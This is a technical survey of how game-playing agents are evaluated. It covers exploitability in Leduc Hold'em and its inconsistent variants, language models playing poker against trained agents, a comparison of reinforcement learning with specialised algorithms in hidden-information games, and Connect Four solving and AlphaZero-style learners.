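The calculation must sum over the opponent's possible cards before choosing the responder's action. In the earlier example, the responder holds a queen, has called a first-round bet and then sees a king turn up. Each player has put in 3 chips, and player one now bets 4 more with every king and half the jacks. Given the queen, the probability of reaching this point is 0.1 against a king and 0.025 against a jack. Leaving raises aside, folding is worth −3 × 0.125 = −0.375 and calling is worth −7 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.025 = −0.525,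 so the responder folds. A faulty program that chose separately for each hidden card would fold to the king and call the jack, for a value of −0.125. This would in effect let the responder see the opponent's card, making the policy look more exploitable than it is.

For Leduc, the walk covers 9,457 states and takes almost no time. Unlike the score of a match between two agents, the result does not depend on luck. The walk also finds weaknesses that ordinary opponents miss. *Student of Games* (2021) reports that three standard reinforcement learning methods and a common search method for games with hidden cards produced highly exploitable Leduc policies.

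Zha, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *RLCard*, a software toolkit for card games, showed that results against a weak opponent can be misleading. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a method designed for a single learner, against a Leduc player that moved at random. They trained a second agent by neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which uses neural networks to approximate fictitious play. The two agents did about equally well against the random player, but NFSP beat DQN by 1.07 big blinds a hand, the big blind being the larger of two forced bets. A CFR policy beat DQN by 1.25. The DQN agent would have lost less by folding every hand, which loses at most one big blind a hand. It raised or called at almost every turn, which works against a random player because that player often folds for no reason.

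Papers also differ in the units they use for exploitability. Some give it in chips per hand, and others in milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h), or thousandths of a big blind. The original Leduc has antes and no blinds, so *Student of Games* and *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) treat the 1-chip ante as the big blind. RLCard's Leduc has a big blind of 2 chips. A loss of 0.1 chips per hand is therefore 100 mbb/h with a 1-chip big blind and 50 mbb/h with a 2-chip one. A paper that used the 1-chip convention and reported NashConv would give 200 mbb/h.

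### Several games under one name

Published Leduc figures are not all comparable even in the same units, because researchers use the name for different games. *Student of Games*, whose learning experiments used OpenSpiel, describes the original rules. So does *Pgx* (2023), a library of fast game simulators, which gives the maximum loss as 13 chips. RLCard replaces the antes with blinds of 1 and 2 chips, so a player can lose 2 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 14. At the first decision, the player with the small blind must add at least one chip or fold, whereas the original game allows a check. An equilibrium policy for one version is therefore generally not an equilibrium for the other.

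PettingZoo, a widely used collection of multi-agent environments, has a Leduc Hold'em environment that wraps the RLCard version and divides the winnings by 2. The introduction on its documentation page gives the rewards as +1 and −1, which contradicts the reward table further down the page.

Other changes go further:

- *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) keeps the antes but sets the bet at 2 chips in both rounds, which lowers the maximum loss to 9.
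- *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) gives a maximum win of 37 chips. At the original stakes, that would take something like six bets in each round.
- Zaciragic, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, use a full 52-card deck and break ties by suit, so that no hand is ever a draw.
- *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses 13 ranks in two suits, but at least gives the game its own name, 13-Leduc.

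RLCard and Pgx leave suits out of the hand they describe to an agent, which is harmless because suits have no effect on the result. Breaking ties by suit changes the game, because it makes one king better than another. A paper that reports Leduc results should therefore state the deck, the forced bets, the bet sizes and the limit on raises, or name the exact software version.

### Language models against trained poker agents

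In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (February 2026), Dai, Lin and colleagues used the RLCard version to test eight language models against four agents: NFSP, DQN, CFR+, and Deep Monte Carlo (DMC), which learns from the results of many games against itself. Each pair played 50 deals, then replayed them with the seats exchanged. The table shows six of the models, followed by two versions of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers trained further.

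| Net result over 100 hands | NFSP | DQN | DMC | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −143.5 | −161 | −124 | −114 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −57.5 | −93 | −73 | −68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +24.5 | −18 | −18 | −25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +41.5 | +60.5 | −22 | −24 |
| GPT-4o | +34 | +53 | −43 | −8 |
| o4-mini | +11 | +20 | −33.5 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with solver feedback | −37 | −64.5 | −43.5 | −34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calling a solver | +11.5 | +18 | +1 | −3 |

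All eight untrained models lost to both CFR+ and DMC, though the three OpenAI models beat NFSP and DQN. Dai and colleagues label the totals as chips, but they are probably in big blinds, the unit RLCard uses to score Leduc hands. Leduc hands in RLCard always end with a whole number of chips changing hands, yet many of the totals end in a half. Their Kuhn Poker totals, from a game without blinds, are all whole. The paper's appendix describes Leduc with 1-chip antes but cites Zaciragic and colleagues, whose version has blinds and 52 cards.

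If the totals are in big blinds, an agent that folded every hand would lose at most 75 over the match. Qwen2.5-3B lost nearly twice that on average, and Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as an agent that always folded.

The small differences in the table could easily be due to luck. If a typical hand moves the score by 2 big blinds, luck shifts a 100-hand total by about 20. Replaying the deals with the seats exchanged removes part of this luck, but a result of −8 or −3 against CFR+ is still hard to distinguish from zero. Southey and colleagues played 200,000 hands for each pairing in the same game. Dai and colleagues could also have avoided matches by asking a model for its move 100 times in each of the 288 information states. Those 28,800 queries would give an estimate of the model's whole policy, from which a program could compute its exploitability.

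The researchers also found three faults in the models' written reasoning. The models relied on rules of thumb, misjudged facts such as the strength of a hand, and sometimes chose a move that contradicted their own reasoning. Another language model graded factual accuracy in Leduc from 0 to 2, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.18 while o4-mini scored 1.56.

Training Qwen2.5-7B had different effects in Kuhn and Leduc. The model first imitated about 5,000 solver decisions with written explanations. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, in one version on the outcomes of hands played against itself. This raised its average result against the four trained agents from −36 to about 0 in Kuhn Poker, but lowered it from −73 to −112 in Leduc. The outcome of a Leduc hand is a poorer guide to each decision, because a hand can involve eight decisions instead of Kuhn's three, and a public card is dealt partway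 through. When the reward was instead based on a solver's regret for each move, the Leduc average improved to −45.

The last row of the table shows the model after it had learned to send its situation to a solver and use the solver's answer. It nearly broke even with CFR+, as expected, since both sides were playing a solver's policy. Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to occasional errors in calling the tool. The result is mostly evidence that the model can use a solver reliably, which is useful but different from reasoning about poker.

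Stronger models have since replaced all of those in the study, and the newer tests mostly use no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet. In early 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced a two-player tournament for leading models. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table, and *Poker Arena* (2026) had seven play 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. These samples are far larger than 100 hands, but the scores depend on which models took part, and nobody can compute a model's exact exploitability in a game as large as no-limit Texas Hold'em.

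### Learning algorithms written by a language model

Li and colleagues also used Leduc as one of four training games in their February 2026 search for better game-solving algorithms. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro started from CFR+ and could change only how the algorithm adds regrets to its running totals, turns those totals into a policy, and averages the policies.

The search produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR. After 1,000 passes, it had the lowest exploitability of the algorithms compared on 15 of the 18 games and was in the top three on the rest. Li and colleagues then removed its components one at a time. The table shows how many times larger each removal typically made the exploitability.

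| Component removed | Four training games | Fourteen unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the first 500 policies out of the average | 180,000 | 100 |
| Shrinking negative regret totals much faster than positive ones | 16,000 | 12 |
| Choosing each policy partly from a prediction of the next regrets | 11 million | 8 |

Starting the average late makes sense because CFR's early policies are close to random, and in a plain average over 1,000 passes the first 500 make up half of the result. The prediction step matters most on the four training games and least on the unseen ones, so much of its large effect on the training games is specific to them.

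A stripped-down version with only these three components had about six times the exploitability of VAD-CFR on the training games but about 24 per cent less on the unseen ones, so it is the better algorithm for solving a new game. However, its 500-pass delay is half of the 1,000 passes in the main comparison. The tests on unseen games also ran for 1,000 passes, so they can't show whether the delay would suit a run of 200 passes or 100,000.

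The unseen games included three-player Leduc, where VAD-CFR brought exploitability below 0.001 while most of the other algorithms levelled off at higher values. CFR's guarantee does not extend to three players, so the measurement is the only evidence for this result. Measuring exploitability requires traversing the whole game tree for every candidate algorithm, which limited the search to games small enough to traverse in full.

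## Seven thousand training runs on larger hidden-information games

Rudolph and colleagues argue that Leduc Hold'em, though small enough for exact measurement, is too small to be a good guide to large games. Each training run in their study lasted 10 million moves, which in Leduc would take an agent through each information state more than 10,000 times on average. Success in Leduc, as in Kuhn Poker, means finding nearly exact probabilities for a few familiar situations. In a large game, playing sensibly in unfamiliar situations matters more than finding exact probabilities, and an algorithm may be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

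Most earlier papers on learning algorithms for hidden-information games gave exact exploitability only for Leduc or similar games. The largest game in the researchers' survey of that work had 24,576 information states. For larger games, authors usually ran matches against opponents they chose themselves, so scores from different papers were not comparable.

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary reinforcement learning, properly tuned, would do as well as or better than specialised algorithms in games with hidden information, and they set out to test this. Many researchers had built the specialised algorithms because they believed that ordinary methods fail in these games when self-play keeps cycling through strategies.

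### Five games with an exact score

| Game | States (billions) | Information states (millions) | First player's average under best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 0.24 | 15.7 | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 | 6.1 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 | 27.3 | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 | 23.3 | 0.55 |

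In Liar's Dice, each player rolls two dice in secret, and the players take turns claiming how many of the four dice show a given face. Each claim must raise the number, or raise the face without lowering the number. A player who doubts the last claim calls "liar", and the winner depends on whether that claim was true. The 20 possible claims have a fixed order, and a game can include or skip each one, so there are 2²⁰ histories. A player can hold 15 different rolls, which brings the total to 15.7 million information states.

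Hex is played on a board of hexagonal cells, and the version here has nine. The first player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and the second tries to connect the left edge to the right. In Dark Hex, neither player sees the other's pieces. As in phantom tic-tac-toe, a player who tries an occupied cell picks another under the classical rules and loses the turn under the abrupt rules.

Three of these games have more information states than a training run has moves, so no agent can visit them all. Classical Dark Hex is unusual because the first player can win every game without randomizing, by trying cells from a fixed list. The second player always loses to this strategy, so a policy's exploitability depends only on how it plays as the first player.

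OpenSpiel's best-response program ran out of memory on all five games on a machine with 256 GB. Rudolph and colleagues wrote a new one that takes 11 to 47 seconds on the same machine, and they report that the full measurement takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware. The new program uses the sequence form, an old way of representing a policy. For each sequence of a player's own actions, it stores the product of the probabilities the player gives them. In Kuhn Poker, player one's entry for checking the queen and then calling is 1 × (α + 1/3).

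If *x* and *y* are the two players' lists, player one's average winnings are *x*ᵀ*Ay*, where *A* holds the payoff for each pair of sequences, weighted by chance. The product *Ay* gives the value of each of player one's sequences against this opponent, and the program then works backward as in the Leduc calculation. *A* would be too large to store, so the program generates its entries as needed. On the board games, it splits the work by the 81 possible pairs of opening moves.

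### The rival methods

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which beat DQN at Leduc, trains one network to respond to the opponent's average behaviour. A second network imitates the average of the agent's past responses, and that average is the final policy.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the neural version of an older method called double oracle. It keeps a growing collection of policies and computes an equilibrium of the small game in which each player picks one policy from the collection. It then trains a new policy to beat that equilibrium and adds it to the collection, so each addition requires a full reinforcement learning run.

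ESCHER represents the regret-based family. It plays sample games and trains networks to estimate regrets, whereas CFR traverses the entire game tree. Earlier sampling methods had to divide each result by the probability of reaching it, which makes the estimates vary widely in long games. ESCHER avoids the division, but it has to explore with uniformly random moves, so it may sample too little of the play that matters.

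Policy gradient methods change the network directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for single agents, limits how far one update can move the policy. It also adds an entropy bonus, a small reward for staying unpredictable. Phasic policy gradient (PPG) is a close relative that does part of its learning in a separate phase. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) puts the same aims into one formula:

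πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of { E[*q*(*A*)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ) }

Here *q*(*A*) is the value of action *A*, and KL measures how different two policies are. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference ρ, usually the uniform policy, with strength α. The third keeps it close to the current policy πₜ, and η sets the step size.

In the coin game from the first section, the matcher's and hider's strategies cycle forever without the pull. With it, and with small enough steps, they settle where each action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power *q*/α. At α = 0.2 the matcher shows heads 42 per cent of the time and the hider 39 per cent, close to the equilibrium's 40 for both, and the pair's exploitability is 0.03. At α = 1 the matcher shows heads 49 per cent of the time and exploitability is 0.10. A weak pull therefore risks cycling, while a strong one makes the players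 settle further from the equilibrium. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on Kuhn and Leduc for three methods, including MMD, and found that exploitability was lowest at intermediate strengths.

The seventh algorithm, R-NaD, is the neural version of the method with a changing reference policy that Perolat and colleagues tried on Kuhn Poker. Rudolph and colleagues classify it as a nonstandard policy gradient method and group it with the specialised algorithms.

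### The runs and their results

The researchers tested 50 settings of each algorithm on each game. They drew each setting by multiplying most of the algorithm's default values by random powers of two, from 1/8 to 8. They trained each setting from three random starting points, which made 5,250 runs. They then retrained the five best settings for each algorithm and game from ten new starting points, which added 1,750 runs. The best of 50 noisy scores is partly due to luck, and retraining from new starting points removes that luck from the results. All the algorithms used a network of the same size. The whole study took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

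PPO, PPG and MMD performed about equally, and none of the specialised algorithms outperformed them on any game. ESCHER was uncompetitive on every game. NFSP and R-NaD matched the policy gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse.

PSRO did badly on three of the four board games. In the tuning round, its median setting had an exploitability of 0.99 or more on all four, so a perfect opponent would win almost every game. It had some success in classical Dark Hex, where several settings found an exact equilibrium from some starting points but not others. It probably succeeded there because a fixed list of moves is enough to win, and PSRO builds its policies out of fixed responses. Training each new policy for up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000 made the results worse, presumably because fewer policies then fit into 10 million moves.

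The researchers also played the tuned agents against one another, with each agent moving first in half the games. The table gives PPO's average result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| PPO's average result against | NFSP | ESCHER | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
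| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Classical Dark Hex has no draws, so PPO's average of 0.52 against ESCHER means it won 76 per cent of games. PPO's average against MMD and PPG was always within 0.03 of zero.

These agents are still far from equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues tested their MMD code, an opponent trained to beat it won about 0.14 per game at phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 at abrupt Dark Hex, and a perfect opponent would win at least as much. Discounted CFR, which stores a separate entry for every information state, reduced these losses to below 0.0005 and about 0.001, respectively, in 512 passes. Anyone who only wanted to solve the five games would use a solver of that kind. The neural methods are interesting because they also run on games too large for a table, and researchers can check them on these five.

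### How PPO came to look weak

PPO had appeared in earlier papers mostly as a baseline that lost, and the weight of its entropy bonus explains much of this. Seven widely used libraries set the default weight between 0 and 0.01, while the weights that did best on average across the five games were between 0.05 and 0.2. The low defaults make sense for a single agent, which needs randomness mainly to explore and can drop it once it has learned what works. In a game with hidden information, randomness is usually part of the solution. Comparing a tuned new algorithm with PPO at its default settings therefore measures the difference in tuning as well as the difference between the methods. Because people believed PPO could not work in these games, they had little reason to search for better settings.

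Rudolph and colleagues suggest that head-to-head results made this worse. For example, someone might tune PPO for rock-paper-scissors by playing it against a frozen agent that favours rock. A run with too little entropy that happens to stop at "always paper" scores 1, and a run that has learned to mix evenly scores 0. The tuner keeps the first, even though an opponent playing scissors would beat it every time. Ranking the runs by exploitability would reverse their order.

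There is less evidence for this second explanation. The ranking from the study's matches agreed with the ranking by exploitability, so cycles among the finished agents did not distort it. The study did not test how poorly PPO would perform if it were tuned by match results.

Every algorithm got the same tuning effort, but the starting points were not quite equal. For the three policy gradient methods, the search was centered around an entropy weight of 0.05, taken from the paper that introduced MMD, which had already tested two of the five games. Most of NFSP's default values came from an OpenSpiel example for Leduc, as did one of R-NaD's. If settings that suit Leduc transfer badly to large games, as the study argues, NFSP in particular began its search further from good settings. The starting point is a weaker explanation for ESCHER's poor results, because most of its defaults came from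 phantom tic-tac-toe and a larger version of Dark Hex.

### Limits, follow-ups and the habit of small games

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have established their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, with hidden moves on a nine-cell board. They use the original versions of NFSP and PSRO and a single regret-based algorithm to represent families with dozens of members, and PSRO's family is especially large. All the algorithms still seemed to be improving when training stopped at 10 million moves, so longer runs might change their ranking.

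Another weakness is that NFSP and PSRO used DQN to find their best responses, so the comparison was partly between DQN and PPO. Yu and colleagues gave both methods PPO instead and compared them with *NashPG*, their own policy gradient method, on seven games from Kuhn Poker to two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. NFSP and PSRO still often learned more slowly than NashPG, and in some games never caught up. This is the closest thing to an independent replication, but it is incomplete because the baselines did not include plain PPO or any regret-based methods. Yu and colleagues left out regret-based methods because Rudolph and colleagues had found them weak, so both papers use ESCHER's poor results to represent the whole family. Newer regret-based methods exist, such as the one that Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, which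 converged faster than the other neural methods they tried.

The same paper has the clearest evidence that results on small games can mislead. Yu and colleagues replaced the update rule inside R-NaD with PPO's. The change could make results worse on Kuhn and Leduc, but it made them much better on the larger games. Anyone who had tested it only on the two small poker games would probably have dropped it.

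*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, published by Fan and Farina in May 2026, returned to three of the five games. Farina had also worked on the original study. Their tuned baselines beat the results Rudolph and colleagues had reported, so the earlier figures understate what these methods can do. Part of the gain may come from longer training. Each run covered about 4.1 million complete games, or at least 20 million moves, since a board game lasts at least five moves.

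Fan and Farina then changed how PPO estimates the value of an action. PPO uses what happened afterwards, but near an equilibrium the moves that follow are random, so an unlucky choice two moves later can make a good bluff look bad. Their version averages over all the moves the policy might have made at each later step. This cut exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with every baseline on all three games, and took about 5 per cent more computation. Their paper also lists 52.4 million information states for Liar's Dice instead of 15.7 million. The larger figure comes from counting a 2 and a 5 as a different roll from a 5 and a 2, and from including finished games.

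The entropy bonus rewards bad moves as much as good ones, because it pulls the agent towards a uniform policy. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) replaced the uniform policy with a slow-moving average of the agent's own past network weights, so that the pull towards a bad move fades once the agent stops making it. To test this, they altered small games, including Kuhn Poker, so that most behaviour is useless, as it is in large games. Each decision becomes a short walk across a grid, and a player who isn't standing on a marked square when time runs out forfeits. Exact exploitability remains easy to compute because only the final square matters. In the grid version of a lopsided rock-paper-scissors, PPO with a shrinking entropy bonus learned nothing for about 7 million moves, while the new method converged within 2 million. On the unaltered games, the gap was small or absent.

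Evaluation methods have changed less than the algorithms. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses Kuhn, Leduc, two sizes of the card game Goofspiel, and a version of Liar's Dice with 192 information states, in which each player has one three-sided die. *BluffJAX* (2026), a new set of fast game simulators, scores two versions of NFSP by their results against a fixed opponent. That opponent is one of the two versions, trained for half as long, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with that opponent. For a fighting game too large for exact calculation, *FootsiesGym* (2026) uses PPO to train a best response against each finished agent. This response may miss a weakness, so its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability.

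In still larger games, matches are the main evidence of how well an agent plays. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduces Ataraxos, which combines self-play reinforcement learning with search during play. Ataraxos beat the most decorated human player of the board game Stratego by a large margin, which is strong evidence of skill but does not measure exploitability.

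### What theory guarantees

For years the specialised algorithms had convergence proofs, at least in their exact forms, and policy gradient methods did not. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that one such method comes close to a regularised equilibrium, the kind the coin players reached above. Their guarantee covers the best policy seen during training, which need not be the last. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved convergence for the final policy. The number of updates and sample games needed to get within ε of an equilibrium grows only polynomially with 1/ε and the size of the game.

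A player who changes one probability in its policy also changes how often later situations arise. The payoff can therefore have local maxima, where a learner that makes only small improvements might stop short of the best policy. In the sequence form, the payoff against a fixed opponent is linear, so every local maximum is a global maximum. Kalogiannis and Farina show that this also holds for the policy itself if the player reaches every information state with some minimum probability. Any policy that small changes cannot improve is then a best response.

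To keep that minimum, each player occasionally starts a game by picking one of its own information states at random, then plays the moves that lead towards it. The players also take turns updating, and one learns faster so that it stays close to a best response while its opponent changes slowly.

The version of PPO that Rudolph and colleagues ran does none of this. It trains one neural network for both seats, whereas the theorem covers policies with separate parameters for every information state. The proof therefore counters the objection that policy gradients are unsound in principle in these games, but it can't be used to predict how well PPO will play after 10 million moves. The exploration rule also needs a list of every information state, which a program can store for phantom tic-tac-toe but not for full-size poker.

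## Connect Four, a solved game with nothing hidden

Two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid with seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest empty cell in its column. The first player to line up four discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins, and the game is a draw if all 42 cells fill up first. Legal play can reach 4,531,985,219,092 positions. Swapping left and right does not change a position's value, so a program that treats mirror images as the same position has only about half as many to evaluate.

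The first player can always win, but only by opening in the centre column. Against the best defence, it wins on move 41, with the last of its 21 discs. Under perfect play, opening next to the centre leads to a draw, and opening in any of the other four columns loses. The advantage depends on the exact size of the board. Tromp, in *John's Connect Four Playground*, lists the results for other grids. With six or eight columns instead of seven, the second player wins. With five or seven rows instead of six, the game is a draw.

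### From two proofs to a complete table

James Allen announced a solution to Connect Four on an internet newsgroup on 1 October 1988. Victor Allis announced his own 15 days later, which he had found with a program built on strategic knowledge of the game. Both were weak solutions, which give the result from the empty board and a strategy that secures it against any reply. A strong solution gives the value of every position that legal play can reach.

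*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2026) measured the difference. A weak proof that always tries the best move first visits about 96 million positions, or one in 47,000 of those a strong solution covers. A weak solution isn't enough to judge a learning agent, because learners make mistakes and reach positions the proof never visited. Takizawa defines an intermediate solution, which covers every position that can arise when one player plays perfectly and the other plays any moves. This takes about 342 million positions, plus 157 million more to support the proof. It would be enough to provide a perfect opponent for any agent from the empty board, but not to grade a game between two imperfect agents.

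To solve the game strongly, Tromp computed the value of every position after eight moves, which took about 40,000 hours on the workstations of the time. From any of those positions, an ordinary search solves the rest of the game in seconds. A subset of 67,557 positions is public in the UCI Machine Learning Repository as *Connect-4* (1995), a dataset for programs that learn to predict the outcome from the board.

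Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 CONNECTFOUR on Consumer Grade Hardware*, built a table that records a win, draw or loss for every position. It takes up 89.6 GB, or about one bit for every six positions. He used binary decision diagrams, which store a large set of positions as a network of yes-or-no questions and share the parts that many positions have in common to save space. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann had counted the positions with these diagrams by 2008, and they and a colleague later estimated that solving the full game would take 93 days on a machine with 192 GB of memory. Böck did it in 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB. He described each board with 50 yes-or-no variables instead of 85, which made the diagrams smaller. A search confirmed the 41-move win in 9.2 seconds with the table and 128 seconds without it.

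### Why perfect play needs no bluffing

Write V(s) for the value of position *s* to the player about to move, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the opponent has just completed a line, V(s) = −1. If the board is full and nobody has a line, V(s) = 0. In every other position,

V(s) = max over legal moves *a* of −V(s after *a*)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and a position's value to the opponent is the negative of its value to the player. If a player's three legal moves lead to positions worth 1, 0 and −1 to the opponent, the third move wins and the current position is worth 1 to the player.

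Every move adds a disc, so a program can solve the game in one pass, working back one disc at a time from full boards of 42 discs to the empty board. Böck's program first listed all the positions for each number of discs. It then marked a position won if some move led to a position lost for the opponent, drawn if it was not won but some move led to a draw, and lost otherwise.

The value of a move in Connect Four depends only on the board it produces, which both players can see, unlike the value of calling with the queen in Kuhn Poker. Always choosing a move with the highest value is therefore an equilibrium policy, and it needs no randomness. A player following it could tell the opponent its exact reply to every position and lose nothing, whereas a Kuhn player who always took the same action in each situation would be exploitable. Choosing at random between equally good moves does no harm,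 but it does not help against a perfect opponent either.

### One reward after up to 42 moves

A learner without Böck's table has to estimate the values from its own games, usually with a neural network. Its only reward is a 1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. There are two common ways to turn this result into a training target for the earlier positions.

The learner can wait until a game ends and use the result as the target for every position in that game. This is simple, but the result reflects both players' later mistakes. If a player has a lost position on move 20 but wins because the opponent blunders on move 30, the learner trains on the move 20 position as a win.

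The other way is to apply the formula above to the learner's own estimates. The target for a position is then the best value the network currently gives to any move. This target is available immediately and doesn't depend on which move the player made. But an untrained network's estimates are mostly noise, so the only reliable targets are for positions one move from the end. Correct values then spread back towards the opening by at most one move per round of updates.

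The estimates in this second method can also grow without limit, a known danger of combining a neural network, targets made from the network's own estimates, and training games that include moves the learner does not think are best. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

### Tree search and AlphaZero

Monte Carlo tree search picks a move by building a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In the basic version, which *Ensemble UCT Needs High Exploitation* (2015) describes, each round has four steps:

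1. Selection: follow the tree down from the current position, choosing moves that have done well or that the search has rarely tried, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: add one new position to the tree.
3. Simulation: finish the game from there with random moves.
4. Backpropagation: carry the result back up the path, and update the average result and the number of visits of each position on it.

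Random moves are a poor guide to how a game should end. Neural versions of the method, which *Beyond Games* (2023) reviews, put an evaluation of the new position in place of the random play-out. The best known is DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its network gives an estimated value for a position and a probability for each move. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest

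Q + *c* × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *c* = 3 and the position has had 100 visits. Move A has Q = 0.2, P = 0.5 and 60 visits, which gives 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. Move B has Q = 0.1, P = 0.2 and 9 visits, which gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The search tries B next, even though A has the higher average result so far.

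AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Its network is trained to predict the share of search visits each move received and, from every position in a game, the final result. The improved network then guides later searches. Because its search is selective, AlphaZero examines far fewer positions than a conventional chess program, 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could learn chess, shogi and Go.

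### A value learner without tree search

AlphaZero's search needs hundreds of network evaluations for every move of every training game. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) tested how well a learner could play without this search. The paper's value learner takes its targets from its own estimates one move ahead, as described above. In training, it plays against itself, choosing the move with the highest estimated value 70 per cent of the time and a random move otherwise. Outside training, it evaluates the board after each of its legal moves, at most seven, and picks the best.

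The AlphaZero agents had the same network body, plus an extra output for move probabilities, and the same amount of training data, about 154 million positions per run. Boige and colleagues trained them with 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 rounds of search per move, five times each from different random starting points. They trained the value learner 20 times to check whether the deadly triad would make it unstable, and no run diverged. They hypothesize that errors may cancel instead of accumulating, because the minus sign in the formula makes an overestimate for one player an underestimate for the other one move earlier. They did not test this.

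They used a perfect solver to grade the agents. It is the program behind the Connect 4 Solver's *Rules of the Game*, which gives each column a positive score for a win and a negative one for a loss, with larger numbers for quicker results. The study has four measures of quality:

- Value error is the average gap between the network's estimate and the true value, over 1,500 positions that cover all stages of the game.
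- Regret is the value of the best move minus the value of the move the agent chose, averaged over the same positions. It is the cost of a single decision, not the running total that counterfactual regret minimisation keeps.
- Error rate is the share of games against the solver that end worse for the agent than the starting position allowed. A companion measure, the blunder rate, counts moves that turn a certain win into a certain loss.
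- The match score is the average result against another agent, counting 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

A network with lower value error can have higher regret, even on a single position. Suppose a player has three moves with true values of 1, 0 and −1. One network estimates them at 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Its average error is 0.5, but it picks the winning move, so its regret is 0. Another network estimates 0.5, 0.6 and −1. Its average error is lower, about 0.37, but it picks the drawing move, so its regret is 1.

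The exploitability measure used for poker would be too coarse here. A best responder always wins when it moves first. When it moves second against an agent that never randomises, it gets the same result every game, either a win, a draw or a loss, so the agent's exploitability can only be 1, 0.5 or 0 respectively. An agent with one losing move in a line that the opponent can force would score 1, the same as an agent that always plays the leftmost open column. Regret and error rate give a finer scale because they count how often mistakes happen.

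Boige and colleagues ran the same comparison on Hex, the connection game from the previous section, on a seven-by-seven board with no hidden moves. The table compares the value learner with the strongest AlphaZero agent, which used 512 rounds of search.

| | Connect Four | Hex, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Value learner better | Value learner better |
| Regret | Close | Value learner better |
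| Error rate against the solver | Close | Value learner better |
| Value learner's match score | −0.09 ± 0.04 | +0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Network evaluations per move | At most 7, against 512 | At most 49, against 512 |
| Approximate training time | 2 hours, against 2 days | 20 hours, against 4 days |

In Connect Four, the value learner estimated who was winning more accurately than AlphaZero but still lost their match. Its score of −0.09 is equivalent to winning 45.5 per cent of games and losing the rest. Value error measures only the accuracy of the network's estimates, while the match result also depends on search. AlphaZero makes at least 73 times as many network evaluations before each move, and a slightly wrong estimate matters less when search can find the refutation a few moves ahead.

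To separate the two effects, Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's search and move probabilities and replaced only its value estimates with the value learner's. The error rate against the solver fell at every search budget. They also tested each set of estimates without the move probabilities, in a plain search several moves deep. Both improved with depth, but the value learner's estimates remained markedly better. So AlphaZero wins the match because it searches deeper, even though its estimates are worse. The swapped agent is only a diagnostic, since it needs two networks and would take more compute to run.

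The choice of method therefore depends on how much computation is available per move. AlphaZero with 512 rounds won narrowly, so it suits someone who wants the strongest player regardless of computation. The value learner comes close with a fraction of the network evaluations, which makes it useful when these are limited. The training times are only rough because the runs used different machines.

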